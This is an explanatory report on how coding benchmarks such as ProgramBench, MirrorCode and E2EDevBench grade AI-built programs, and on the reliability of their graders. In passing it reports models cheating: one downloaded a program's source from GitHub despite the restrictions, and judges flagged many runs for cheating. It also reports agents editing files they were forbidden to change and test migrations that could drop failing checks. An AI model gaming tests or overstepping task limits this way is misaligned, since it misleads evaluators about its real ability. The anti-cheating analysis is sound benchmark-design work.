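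Of the nine models that Catasta evaluated, the three strongest passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their builds. The second figure is lower because a single failed plan means the product doesn't fully work. If each of 32 plans passed independently with probability 0.98, all of them would pass in about 52% of builds. The actual figure can be higher because failures tend to cluster, as when one broken page makes several plans fail in the same build without affecting other builds.

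If one model passed 98% of the plans and 65% of its builds passed every plan, it failed an average of 0.64 plans per build. The 35% of builds that failed would then average fewer than two failed plans each. The typical failed product would be nearly complete, with a fault or two among about 32 things a user might try.

When a system builds a product over a series of requests, each new feature can break an old one, and the system has to detect the damage. A model that has a 97% chance of handling each request without leaving a fault would deliver about 65% of its products intact after 14 requests.

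Mistakes by the browser agent accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly failed one working feature in 100, a flawless product with 32 plans would pass only about 72% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the agent could wrongly fail only about one plan in 600. Catasta validated the grading protocol specifically to keep the strict score reliable. Vibe Code Bench's evaluators sometimes disagreed on most steps, so they would be far too unreliable for this kind of score.

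When a model passes 98% of the plans, the agent can have wrongly failed at most 2% of them. But mistakes on that 2% would be enough to explain the whole gap between 98% and 65%, so a high plan score doesn't remove the need to check the grader.

Rerunning each failed plan would remove many of the agent's random mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on one plan in 100 would make mistakes on both attempts only once in 10,000 plans, if the attempts were independent. Rerunning wouldn't help when the plan expects something the request never mentioned, because the agent would reject the same working feature every time. It would also give an unreliable program a second chance to pass.

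Most of the earlier failures probably came from faults in the builds, not grading errors. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The third release could not have reached 53% if the grader wrongly failed most good products. None of the open-weight models delivered a fully working product.

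Whether the strict score is appropriate depends on who receives the product. Replit's users build software without writing code, so many could not fix the last fault themselves. For them, a product that is 98% finished may be unusable, while a professional developer might fix the same fault in minutes. The strict score also gives every plan equal weight, so a broken export button counts as much as a broken login page.

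Modeling the products on well-known software probably reduces false rejections, because a system that follows the original's conventions will often do what the test plan requires even where the request leaves the behavior open. If a request for a chat program doesn't specify what the Enter key does, most systems will make it send the message, as familiar chat programs do. A system that made Enter start a new line and added a "Send" button would also meet the request, but it could fail a test plan in which the browser agent presses Enter to send.

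## Using a running program as the reference

A browser agent's test plan can rely on the Enter key sending a message even if the request never mentions that key. A benchmark can close such gaps by giving the system a finished program and asking it to write a new one that behaves the same way. The system can run the original with any input and see what happens, but cannot read its code.

Suppose the program to imitate is a command-line to-do list. Its readme explains how to add an item and mark it as done, but not what happens if the title is empty. A developer working only from the readme could reasonably make the program print an error, ignore the command or store a blank item. If the developer can also run the original program, they can type `todo add ""`, see `error: empty title`, and copy that behavior. They can still choose any file layout and internal names.

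The task here is to reproduce the program, so its accidental features become requirements. Such features would have made it unfair to grade the web to-do lists against a recorded reference.

The earlier notation shows what this achieves. Let $P(x)$ be what the reference program does with input $x$. The valid implementations are the programs that do the same with every input:

$$V = \{Q : Q(x) = P(x) \text{ for every } x\}$$

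A grader can try only a finite set of inputs $T$, so it accepts

$$A = \{Q : Q(x) = P(x) \text{ for every } x \in T\}$$

Any program that matches the reference on every input also matches it on the inputs in $T$, so $V$ lies inside $A$. In theory, this eliminates false rejections, but false acceptances remain. Yang and colleagues therefore describe a program that fails their benchmark as definitely incorrect, while one that passes may still differ from the reference on untested inputs.

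The argument assumes that the reference does the same thing every time it receives the same input. It leaves open whether the system could realistically have discovered what the reference does with every input in $T$, and whether a user would want an identical copy. Most of the disagreement about these benchmarks concerns those two questions.

### How a ProgramBench task is made

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, is the largest benchmark of this kind that covers complete programs. John Yang said on the BenchTalks podcast that Commit0, which provides code skeletons, inspired it, but he wanted the model to write the whole solution.

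Each task starts from a public repository that produces a standalone program, usually written in a compiled language such as Rust, Go or C. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out how to compile the source code and saves the commands in a build script.

The agent then writes the tests. It reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, runs the program with many inputs, and turns what it observes into checks. It then measures which lines of the source code the tests reach and writes more tests for the lines they miss. When Yang and colleagues asked for a full test suite in a single prompt, they got about 28 tests per program. Six prompts on separate topics, such as flags and help text, produced about 52. When the agent repeatedly measured coverage and added tests, most programs ended up with between 200 and 2,000.

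About a fifth of the tests come from the original projects. Those projects could not have supplied enough on their own, because 59 of the 200 had no tests and most of the others had mainly unit tests tied to the original code.

One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses some random data and checks that the program can verify the compressed file. It then changes one byte in the middle of the file and checks that verification fails. A new program could use a different compression format and still pass this test. Other tests compare exact text, such as one for the PHP interpreter that runs a short script with two arguments and checks the printed argument count.

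A test can also be too weak, for instance if it only checks that the program ended without an error. Yang and colleagues look for such tests with a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, and the agent has to revise whatever the linter flags. They then discard tests that don't pass consistently over several runs on the original program, as well as tests that a dummy program passes.

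One of the linter's rules flags tests that accept either of two results, such as output beginning with `gcc -c` or with `clang -c`, two common ways to start a C compiler. A fair test might have to accept both if the system had only a description, but when it can run the reference program, only one result matches, and a test that also accepts the other is too loose. Pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on tests written with the linter, but the four models ranked in the same order.

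In the last step, Yang and colleagues copy the compiled program into a clean environment, together with its user documentation and any files the system could not easily make itself, such as images. The system may run the program but not read the file, so it cannot decompile it. It also has no internet access, because in early trials Claude Opus 4.5 recognized one program from its help text and downloaded the source code from GitHub. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but prohibited looking up the source, a panel of nine model judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating, though they often disagreed about what counted.

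The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests for its 200 programs. The median program has 770, and the largest suite has 14,645.

### How much of the program the tests reach

The tests can stand in for the program only if they exercise most of it. Yang and colleagues measured line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, for 100 of the projects. The generated tests reached 79.7% on average and the developers' own tests 56.8%.

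A stricter comparison uses only projects whose developers also test the finished program from outside. Yang and colleagues found 12 of these. On average, the generated tests reached 62.2% of the lines, against 66.1% for the developers' tests. The generated tests did better on six projects and were more than 10 points behind on four, though Yang and colleagues' text counts only two such gaps. The widest gap was for Typst, a typesetting system, where the generated tests reached 65.7% and the developers' tests 85.1%. Both sets of tests reached few lines of Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code: 13% for the generated tests and 24.8% for the developers'.

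A copy of Doxygen could lack most of the original's features and still pass the tests, although few of the 200 programs are likely to have such poor test coverage. Coverage can also overstate how much a test suite checks, because a line counts as covered if it runs, even if no test checks its result. Anyone with the original program can easily extend the tests by running it to produce more expected results.

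### Tests for things nobody could know

Yang and colleagues call a test overspecified if it checks something that the instructions don't state and that a system cannot discover while working. They looked for such tests in all 200 tasks and found none that used a flag or subcommand missing from the documentation.

They also looked for output that depends on how a program works internally. For example, the last digits of a calculation can change if a program adds the same numbers in a different order. They identified five programs where this could happen: a calculator, a molecular simulator, a plotting tool and two packages for map data. Their tests mostly check flags, file formats and text, and Yang and colleagues found none that depended on such digits.

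The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* disputes the first result. One task is seqtk, a toolkit for processing biological sequences. According to the essay, the seqtk tests use two subcommands (one is `kfreq`) that appear nowhere in the documentation given to the system, and the agent that wrote the tests had this information. If that is right, the audit missed at least one program.

The cause would be that the agent writing the tests can read the source code and tries to reach every line, while the system being tested can observe the program only from outside. The essay's extreme example is a program that behaves normally until it receives one secret string. A system could in principle try that string, but it would have no reason to. Yang and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that finding edge cases is part of the challenge, and that a program with important features nobody could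 find would be defective.

Even a few such tests would matter, because ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if every test passes. Suppose one test in 1,000, or about 250 in the whole benchmark, depends on something undiscoverable, and that these tests are scattered at random. A typical task, with 770 tests, would then have a probability of $1 - 0.999^{770}$, or about 54%, of containing at least one and so being impossible to solve. In practice, such tests would probably cluster in a few programs, as they seem to in seqtk, and so make fewer tasks impossible.

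The published task files contain many tests marked as ignored because the original program fails them. One task has 79, about a tenth of its total. A reader's comment on the essay raises this as a concern, but the filter is meant to exclude these tests, since in each case the agent expected something the program doesn't do.

### Behavior that systems could find but don't

Many failures have a simpler explanation than an impossible test. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents explore the programs they have to rebuild. Its main example is gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. Gomplate has a large library of built-in functions, in groups such as mathematics, text and networks, but its readme shows only a few of them.

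GPT-5.5 listed all the groups in its fourth step but never mentioned six of them in the next 25 steps. Its finished program left those six out, which caused 126 tests to fail. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mostly tried the functions that the readme file mentions. It also got wrong how the function `Seq` receives its arguments. It rewrote that part of the program five times without checking the documentation again, and 25 of the 43 tests for `Seq` failed. These tests were fair, because the models had either seen the information or could have obtained it with one command.

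Chen and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents. The first explores the program by trying inputs at the limits, provoking errors, combining flags and comparing the outputs of similar inputs, and writes a specification under six headings. The second writes the code from this specification, and can still run the original program if something is unclear.

They tested this on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with four models. The test pass rate rose by between 6.9% and 21.3%, depending on the model, and the share of the original program reached by the agents' probing rose by between 9.4% and 18.5%. The extra agent also uses more computation, which may explain some of the gain, but the result suggests that insufficient exploration was lowering scores, along with weak programming.

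The exploring agent has to decide when its specification is complete, because nothing in the task indicates this. A description-based benchmark would list the program's functions, but here the system has to find them itself, which is closer to the work that fixed interfaces remove.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, developed a similar benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April 2026, and the full version appeared in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The benchmark has 25 programs, an eighth as many as ProgramBench, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. One of the larger programs is Pkl, Apple's configuration language, with 61,000 lines of code (Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026).

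In MirrorCode, as in ProgramBench, the system can run the original program but not read its code, and has no internet access. Epoch AI describes several differences between the two, most of which make the target clearer. The system receives example tests as well as documentation, and can check its program against the tests at any time. On average 34% of the tests remain hidden, so a system cannot just store the right answer for each test. MirrorCode also specifies the programming language, and the same program is a separate task for each language. Systems get far larger budgets than in most benchmarks, with single runs lasting up to 19 days.

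To pass a test, a command-line program must print exactly the same text as the original, in both its normal output and its error output. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, visible and hidden.

To prevent cheating, Epoch AI copies the system's code into a separate grading environment that lacks the original program, so a solution that secretly calls the original fails. It also instructed agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

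The visible tests make a large practical difference because a system that has read hundreds of them knows whether they compare the wording of error messages, how they treat blank lines, and which features they cover. ProgramBench reveals none of its tests. The benchmarks' builders also treat unusual behavior differently. Yang and colleagues accept any observable, repeatable behavior in ProgramBench, but they report that MirrorCode's preliminary version used hand-picked programs whose behavior was closer to a specification than to a puzzle.

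### When one test in 2,001 fails

Gotree is a MirrorCode program for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours.

According to a footnote on the same page, the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case of a rarely used command that changes date annotations. The task is therefore unsolved under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule, although Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect and describes the task as solved in the main text.

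The test fails whenever the output text differs from the original, whether the date is wrong or the difference is harmless. A biologist would care about a wrong date but probably wouldn't notice a harmless difference.

Exact comparison can fail a program for improving on the original. The Quickstrom tests of web to-do lists, described earlier, treated a wrong plural in the counter as a bug. Suppose the original command-line to-do list prints `1 items left`. A program that correctly prints `1 item left` fails, and to pass, its developer has to notice the bug and reproduce it. If the bug has a complicated cause, so that the wrong text appears only for certain lists, reproducing it can take more work than writing the feature correctly.

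Yang and colleagues defend exactness by arguing that nobody can reliably separate meaningful behavior from accidents. They tried to do it by hand over several rounds and concluded that the distinction was too subjective to apply at scale. Their example is the eighth decimal digit of a result, which is irrelevant in most programs but matters in one that calculates a satellite's path. Exact copies of command-line tools are also useful because other programs often read their output. A script that looks for `1 items left` stops working when someone corrects the grammar.

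That defense works for a replacement that has to fit into an existing system. It is less convincing if the score is supposed to measure the ability to build software, because a customer who wants a to-do list doesn't want the original's mistakes.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes two ways to relax the comparison. The first is to check whether other software that depends on the program still works with the new version. For example, one can test a C compiler by compiling the Linux kernel with it and seeing whether the kernel runs. A difference in wording would then lower the score only if other software relied on it. The second is to give important tests more weight than tests of obscure features, so that failing the test of gotree's date command would lose a fraction of a point. Someone would then have to decide which features are important, and Yang and colleagues found that kind of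 decision too subjective.

### Rebuilding libraries in another language

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to libraries. The benchmark has 400 tasks that turn Python code into JavaScript and 200 that turn C or C++ into Rust. A language model writes short test programs that call a library's functions, and the original library supplies the expected results. Zhang and colleagues run each test case 20 times and discard it if the output ever changes, for example because it contains the time or a memory address.

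The system receives a description of the functions and four example cases, and may not use external packages. Every output for a task must match the original's character for character. Each test program makes between one and 20 calls to the library, so a task may test only a small part of it.

Exact matching becomes stricter when the language changes, for reasons that have little to do with the library. Python prints the floating-point number one as `1.0`, while JavaScript prints it as `1`. A JavaScript version that calculates correctly can therefore fail until its developer copies Python's number formatting. The four examples may reveal this difference, but they can't reveal all such differences.

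In RepoZero's basic setup, only the grader can use the original program as a reference, so the system must infer any missing detail. Zhang and colleagues also propose a workflow in which a second agent creates new test cases, runs the original program to get the correct results, and reports any errors to the agent writing the code. This workflow makes RepoZero more like the other two benchmarks.

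Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results in the first evaluation. With the OpenHands agent, it solved 51% of the JavaScript tasks and 45% of the Rust tasks.

### Scores from May to October 2026

No model fully solved a ProgramBench task in the original paper. GPT-5.5 solved the first one within a week, and scores have risen a great deal since. Vals AI now keeps a ProgramBench leaderboard, using the same simple agent program and limits of 1,000 steps and six hours as the paper.

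| Date | Leading model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% |
| May 11, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| October 12, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 65.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87.0% of the tests on average, compared with 52.0% for the best of the nine models in the original paper. It passed every test for 37 programs, so none of those tests is impossible.

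Another 93 programs passed at least 95% of their tests but not all of them. For the median program, a 95% pass rate still allows 38 failures. On the benchmark's website, Yang and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing rule by noting that every task includes very easy tests, such as whether the program prints help text, so an average makes a poor program look good. They add that a single failed test can reveal a serious fault.

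The average share of tests passed and the number of programs fully solved can rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra passed more tests on average than Claude Fable 5.1 (85.4% against 82.7%) but fully solved fewer programs (11 against 14).

MirrorCode's first scores were much higher than ProgramBench's. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI, quoted by Clark, estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

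The same model fully solved more than half of MirrorCode's tasks and none of ProgramBench's, although both benchmarks require every test to pass. The benchmarks use different programs and budgets, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But MirrorCode's visible tests and selected programs probably explain a good part of the gap. If so, ProgramBench's zeros in May reflected the difficulty of discovering every tested detail as well as the difficulty of writing a large program.

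Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Its scores can't be compared with the 56%.

### Programs the models have seen before

All the programs in ProgramBench are open source, and Yang and colleagues consider it certain that they were in the models' training data. Restricting the working environment can't remove the advantage of remembering the source code. For example, a model might recall that seqtk has a `kfreq` subcommand even though the documentation doesn't mention it. A model can therefore pass an unfair test from memory, which can hide the unfairness, as happened with the parameter `edit_only` in SWE-bench Verified.

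To test how much the models relied on memory of the original programs, Yang and colleagues required them to use a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. This rules out word-for-word copying as the main source of the scores. Memory could still contribute, because a model that remembers how a program works can express the same logic in another language.

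Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the failures are weaker evidence for it than the successes, because models may have memorized parts of famous programs, which may also be larger and harder to rebuild. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, which prevents developers from training on those tasks directly.

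### Programs that don't exist yet

This method needs a finished program whose behavior a test can record. ProgramBench excludes programs that depend on the internet, such as a terminal reader for Wikipedia, but includes 18 networking tools that a system can try out against a server on the same machine. All three benchmarks discard tests with varying results or choose programs with consistent results. They therefore cover command-line tools and libraries with predictable output, but few of the web applications that people often ask coding agents to build.

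The tests also don't measure efficiency. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could pass even if it were orders of magnitude slower than the original or used far more memory.

Rebuilding existing software is useful in itself, as with the C package behind WFDB-x, but it involves little of the work of finding out what a customer wants. Yang and colleagues compare running the reference program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. Unlike the program, which produces the same output every time, a product manager may not have decided yet, may contradict an earlier answer, or may see the result and realize that something else would be better.

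A system can therefore do well on these benchmarks without noticing that a request is incomplete and without choosing a sensible default. For the three web to-do lists, no existing program could determine what the button should be called.

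## Adapting the tests or judging the code with a language model

If the task doesn't specify a name for the button in a to-do list, the grader has to handle whatever name each system picks. A browser agent can do that for web pages, as in ViBench 2.0. A Python library has no page, so its grader has to navigate unfamiliar code.

Benchmark builders have used language models for grading in two ways. One is to have the model rewrite the reference project's tests to fit each submission, so that a test written for `remove_item` calls `delete_item` in a program that uses that name. The other is to have the model read the submitted code and judge whether it meets each requirement. Both allow submissions to differ in design, but the model's mistakes affect the score.

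### Early ratings of whole projects

Automatic ratings of freely designed projects go back to systems such as ChatDev, in which several language-model agents play the roles of a software team. ChatDev's developers tested it on SRDD, a collection of small applications and games. Zeng and colleagues consider the usual measures of that period superficial. "Completeness" depended on whether the code contained placeholders such as "TODO". "Consistency" measured how similar the requirements and the code were after a model converted each to a list of numbers. "Executability" often meant only that the program ran without crashing.

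A to-do list app whose "Add" button does nothing could score well on all of these measures, because it has no placeholders, it starts without crashing, and its code contains many words, such as "item" and "done", that also appear in the requirements.

### Migrated tests and three verdicts

For E2EDevBench, Zeng and colleagues combined test rewriting with a model judge. The benchmark's 50 Python packages average about 2,000 lines and 120 tests each. When the system being tested finishes, a separate coding agent, the *test migration agent*, adapts the original project's tests to the new program. Technical restrictions stop this agent from changing the submitted code, so it can't repair a program to make a test pass.

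A model judge then receives the requirements, the submitted code and the test results. It judges three times, independently, whether each requirement is implemented. A requirement counts as implemented only if all three verdicts are positive. The benchmark's main score is the share of requirements implemented, and the test pass rate is a secondary measure.

Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of organizing the work, each with two Gemini models:

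| Workflow | Model | Requirements implemented | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.46% | 76.57% |
| One agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.97% | 76.21% |
| Developer, then tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.47% | 75.38% |
| Developer, then tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.50% | 79.95% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.63% | 67.18% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.79% | 63.27% |

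They conclude that the best system met about half the requirements and failed the other half, but the verdicts support the first part better than the second. For that system, the judge's three verdicts were all "implemented" for an average of 31.3 requirements per project and all "not implemented" for 16.1. The percentages imply about 58.5 requirements per project, so the verdicts must have differed on about 11 of them, or 19%. Only 28% of the requirements were unanimously unmet. If every disputed feature actually worked, the score would be 72% instead of 53.5%.

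The two measures broadly agree on which workflow is best and which is worst, but with the three-agent workflow, Flash passed more tests than Pro while meeting fewer requirements. The test pass rates are much higher and much closer together than the requirement scores.

One likely reason is that the pass rates seem to include tests the systems wrote themselves. On average, the systems passed 93% of their own tests but only 60% of the migrated ones. The average number of tests per project ranged from 37 to 55 across systems, although all of them were building the same 50 packages.

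### What a migrated test can lose

The original deletion test for the Django to-do list imports `Item` from `models.py`, calls `remove_item`, and checks that the `deleted_at` column contains a date. A submission might instead keep its data in `store.py`, name the function `delete_item`, and erase the row. A good migration of the test changes the two names and replaces the date check with a check that the item is no longer in the list.

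A careless migration changes the names and drops the date check without replacing it, because the new program has no `deleted_at` column. The test then passes if `delete_item` runs without an error, even if the item stays in the list. The agent could also read the submitted code and take the test's expected result from it. If `delete_item` only hides the item until the page reloads, such a test would pass despite the bug.

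Missing features cause another problem. If the submission has no way to delete an item, the migration agent has nothing to call when it adapts the deletion test. It should write a test that fails, but it could drop the test instead. Suppose a submission passes eight of the ten original tests and lacks the features that the other two cover. It scores 80% if the agent keeps all ten tests and 100% if it drops those two.

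The figures for E2EDevBench suggest that something like this may happen on a large scale. The original projects average 120 tests, but the migrated suites average only about 25. Part of the difference may come from how Zeng and colleagues count tests, or from merging several old tests into one, but some of it probably comes from checks lost in the migration.

Zeng and colleagues judge the migration by what the new tests add to the systems' own tests. Together they cover 20% more lines than the systems' own tests alone, and the new tests' lower pass rate suggests that they find faults the systems missed. But a badly adapted test also fails, so the low pass rate can't show that the migration worked. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened SWE-bench tests, they checked each new test by running it on the original fix. That check isn't possible here, because a test rewritten to call `delete_item` in `store.py`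 can't run on the original project.

### Code that exists but cannot run

The judge has to decide from the code and the test results whether a feature works. Suppose the submission has a correct `delete_item` function but lacks the line connecting it to the page's "delete" button. A judge reading the code finds a function that meets the requirement. A migrated test that calls the function directly passes, so neither step detects that clicking the button does nothing.

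The rule that all three verdicts must agree can cause working features to be rejected. If the judge recognizes a working feature 90% of the time and its three verdicts are independent, it accepts the feature all three times only 73% of the time. A to-do list that meets all ten of its requirements would then score about 7 out of 10 on average. If the judge wrongly accepts a missing feature 10% of the time, it does so all three times in only 1 in 1,000 cases. A majority vote would accept 97% of the working features and about 3% of the missing ones.

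The rule makes sense if false acceptances are much worse than false rejections, but it counts doubtful cases as failures. Like rerunning a browser agent, it also can't correct a consistent mistake, such as not recognizing a "+" button as a way to add items.

Disputed verdicts also make a system look less consistent. When Zeng and colleagues ran the best workflow three times, it met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one. They suggest taking the best of several runs to capture these successes, but some may come from the judge changing its verdict on much the same code.

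The requirements can also cause false rejections. Zeng and colleagues sorted 1,000 unmet requirements by type of failure, and 10.4% involved a wrong function signature or a similar violation of the required structure, such as a class that inherits from the wrong parent. The requirements came from the original source code, and some of its design seems to have ended up in them. As a result, a system that chooses its own files can still fail a requirement that only a programmer would care about.

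### Checking the judge against people

To validate the judge, Zeng and colleagues chose ten generated projects at random, with 546 requirements, and asked three graduate students in computer science to mark each requirement. The judge agreed with each student on 76% to 84% of the requirements, almost as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%).

That is a good result for the judge, but the task is hard even for people. Two trained students who read the same code and the same sentence disagreed on roughly one requirement in six. The judge and the students may also overlook the same faults, such as the missing connection to the "delete" button.

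Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the requirements, migrated the tests and judged the results, and was also one of the two models under test. If it misread a sentence the same way when writing the code and when judging it, it would approve its own mistake. The comparison with people limits how common this can be, but ten projects are too few to rule it out for a particular kind of requirement.

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PRDBench, a benchmark of 50 whole Python projects with 1,258 criteria. Most criteria consist of a command to run and the output to expect. The judge is an agent that runs the command, reads the log or compares the files, and gives 2 points for a pass, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't run.

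The judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, trained for this work on evaluations by a larger model. The larger model produced 2,147 evaluations, and the 911 that matched the human scores and used tools sensibly became the training examples. The test set had 513 criteria for projects by agents whose work also appeared in the training examples, and 605 for projects by agents whose work didn't.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to smaller tasks. Its benchmark, PACE-Bench, covers 43 changes to existing business software and has 750 criteria, each with a list of permitted alternatives. The judge first gathers the relevant code and the connections that make it reachable, then must cite evidence for each verdict. This is meant to catch cases like the unconnected "delete" function.

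| Benchmark and judge | What the judge works from | Verdicts compared with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2EDevBench | requirements in prose, code, test results | 546 | 76% to 84% |
| PRDBench, trained judge | commands with expected output | 513 and 605 | 91.75% and 92.69% |
| PRDBench, three general models | commands with expected output | 513 and 605 | 87% to 91% |
| PACE-Bench | detailed criteria, code and its connections | 750 | 95.2% |

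Agreement is higher where the judge has more definite material, but the models, tasks and scoring scales also differ, so it's unclear how much the material contributed. The choice of model clearly matters. Before its special training, Qwen3-Coder-30B agreed with people on only 70.52% of the first set of PRDBench criteria and 55.46% of the second. People agreed with one another on about 96%, so even the trained judge was a few points behind.

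The judges also differed in stability. The trained judge gave the same score in three runs for 94% of PRDBench's criteria, while in E2EDevBench the verdicts differed on about 19% of the requirements for the best system.

A judge with high agreement on single criteria can still get at least one wrong on most tasks. PACE-Bench averages about 17 criteria per task, so a judge that was right about each one 95.2% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 17 right on only 43% of tasks.

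PACE-Bench also tests its judge on deliberately bad submissions. The judge gave no credit to an unchanged repository, unrelated changes or a solution to a different task. Other submissions had the expected names in the expected places, but their functions were empty. None of these earned full credit for a criterion, but three earned partial credit, which counts as half. In the to-do list, that would be half credit for an empty `delete_item`.

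### Adapting the tests while judging

PRDBench's main setting requires each project to work with prescribed commands and function names. Fu and colleagues also tried a setting in which the agents wrote their programs from the requirements alone and the judge adapted the test commands to the code.

The ranking of the agents stayed about the same, but the differences between them shrank. Fu and colleagues could not tell how many failures were mistakes in the programs and how many were the judge's mistakes in rewriting the commands. They concluded that fixed interfaces are more reliable for now and described the free setting as a proof of concept. Their judge had agreed with people on more than 90% of the criteria when the interface was fixed, but that figure doesn't carry over to tasks where it also has to rewrite the tests.

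Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adapts tests more narrowly in FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to existing projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model makes small changes to the tests when a submission uses different function names or error wording. The tests then run normally. This leaves less room for error than migrating a whole suite, because most of the names already exist in the repository.

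The tool could also change the application code to fit the tests, though Zeng and colleagues prohibit this. Changing the code is sometimes simpler, for example when a test expects a function called `remove_item` and a one-line alias would do. But a model that edits the submission could also add the missing line that connects the "delete" button, and the program would get credit for the grader's repair.

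Before finalizing a task, each FrontierCode task author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it past the grader. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, and a grader that rejects it is too rigid. One alternative can't represent every valid design, but trying one directly tests whether the grader accepts a different implementation, and most of the benchmarks described so far don't include this check.

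Cognition says its benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Elsewhere in the announcement, it applies the figure only to wrongly accepted solutions and compares its benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro alone, so it is unclear how much the method reduces false rejections.

### Reviewing code for broken rules

ProjDevBench gives its model judge a smaller role. Code review makes up 20% of the score, and within it scripts check the explicit rules while the judge handles subtler cases. Lu and colleagues found submissions where the agent had saved its work locally but never uploaded it, given the executable the wrong name, or changed files that the task did not allow it to change.

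The judge's yes-or-no decisions on rule violations matched the majority opinion of several human reviewers in 85.2% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71, where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reasonable for a component that makes up a fifth of the score, but much less so for deciding whether a whole project passes.

The results also show that a good code review is weak evidence that a program works. On tasks that started from scratch, Gemini 3 Pro in Google's command-line agent scored 94.20 out of 100 for code review and 35.53 for running correctly. The two scores don't contradict each other, because the review looked for broken rules.

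### Yes-or-no questions and overall scores

Instead of making many small decisions, a model can give the project one overall score. People struggle to do this consistently, and models seem to do worse. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared three older models with a human reviewer on 200 programming problems. For the best of them, GPT-3.5, agreement (kappa) was 0.64 when scores could differ by up to three points, but only 0.38 when they had to be within one point. Under the one-point limit, the other two models fell to 0.30 and 0.25.

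Small differences between overall scores therefore mean little. Newer models probably do better, but the problem comes partly from asking for an overall score. If one reviewer gives a to-do list 6 out of 10 and another gives it 8, they may disagree about whether deletion works or about how much deletion matters. If they answer a separate question about each feature, they can find the disagreement and test it. The benchmark can also report which features were missing, and its builders can check each verdict against a person's.

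Itemized questions also have weaknesses. Someone has to write a complete list, and a vague item such as "the application handles errors properly" takes as much personal judgment as an overall score. How much each item should count is also a matter of opinion. Splitting requirements into items can hide faults that appear only when features interact. For example, adding and filtering may each work in the to-do list while a newly added item fails to appear under the active filter.

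PACE-Bench's results suggest that the hardest criteria are those the requirements don't spell out. Average scores were 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria had to be inferred, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half did. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the difficulty of interpreting requirements, but a judge is also most likely to penalize a reasonable alternative when the criteria are inferred.

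In *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), systems build 61 Python projects from requirements and design diagrams, and people give the overall scores. A model-based tool called DeepWiki reads each finished project and writes a description of its requirements and a diagram of its classes. One programmer corrects these, and another compares them with the original requirements and diagram and scores each from 0 to 4.

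The best average scores were 2.29 for requirements and 2.67 for architecture, while the best average test pass rate was 19.39%. So a project could appear to meet more than half of what people looked for and still fail most of its tests. This may be partly because the second programmer compares descriptions. An accurate description of a to-do list's code mentions deletion even if an import error prevents the program from starting.

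The human scores and the tests also responded differently when the models wrote the code differently. On the smallest projects, writing one file at a time instead of everything at once lowered the average requirements score from 2.60 to 1.43, but the test pass rate only from 25.48% to 21.79%. On projects of 1,000 to 2,000 lines, it raised both. RealBench's architecture score depends on how closely the code resembles the original design, which is fair only because the systems receive that design.

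### Would a maintainer accept it?

Some developers argue that code should be judged by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, because meeting the requirements isn't enough. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result is more useful for interpreting the scores than for judging what the agents could achieve.

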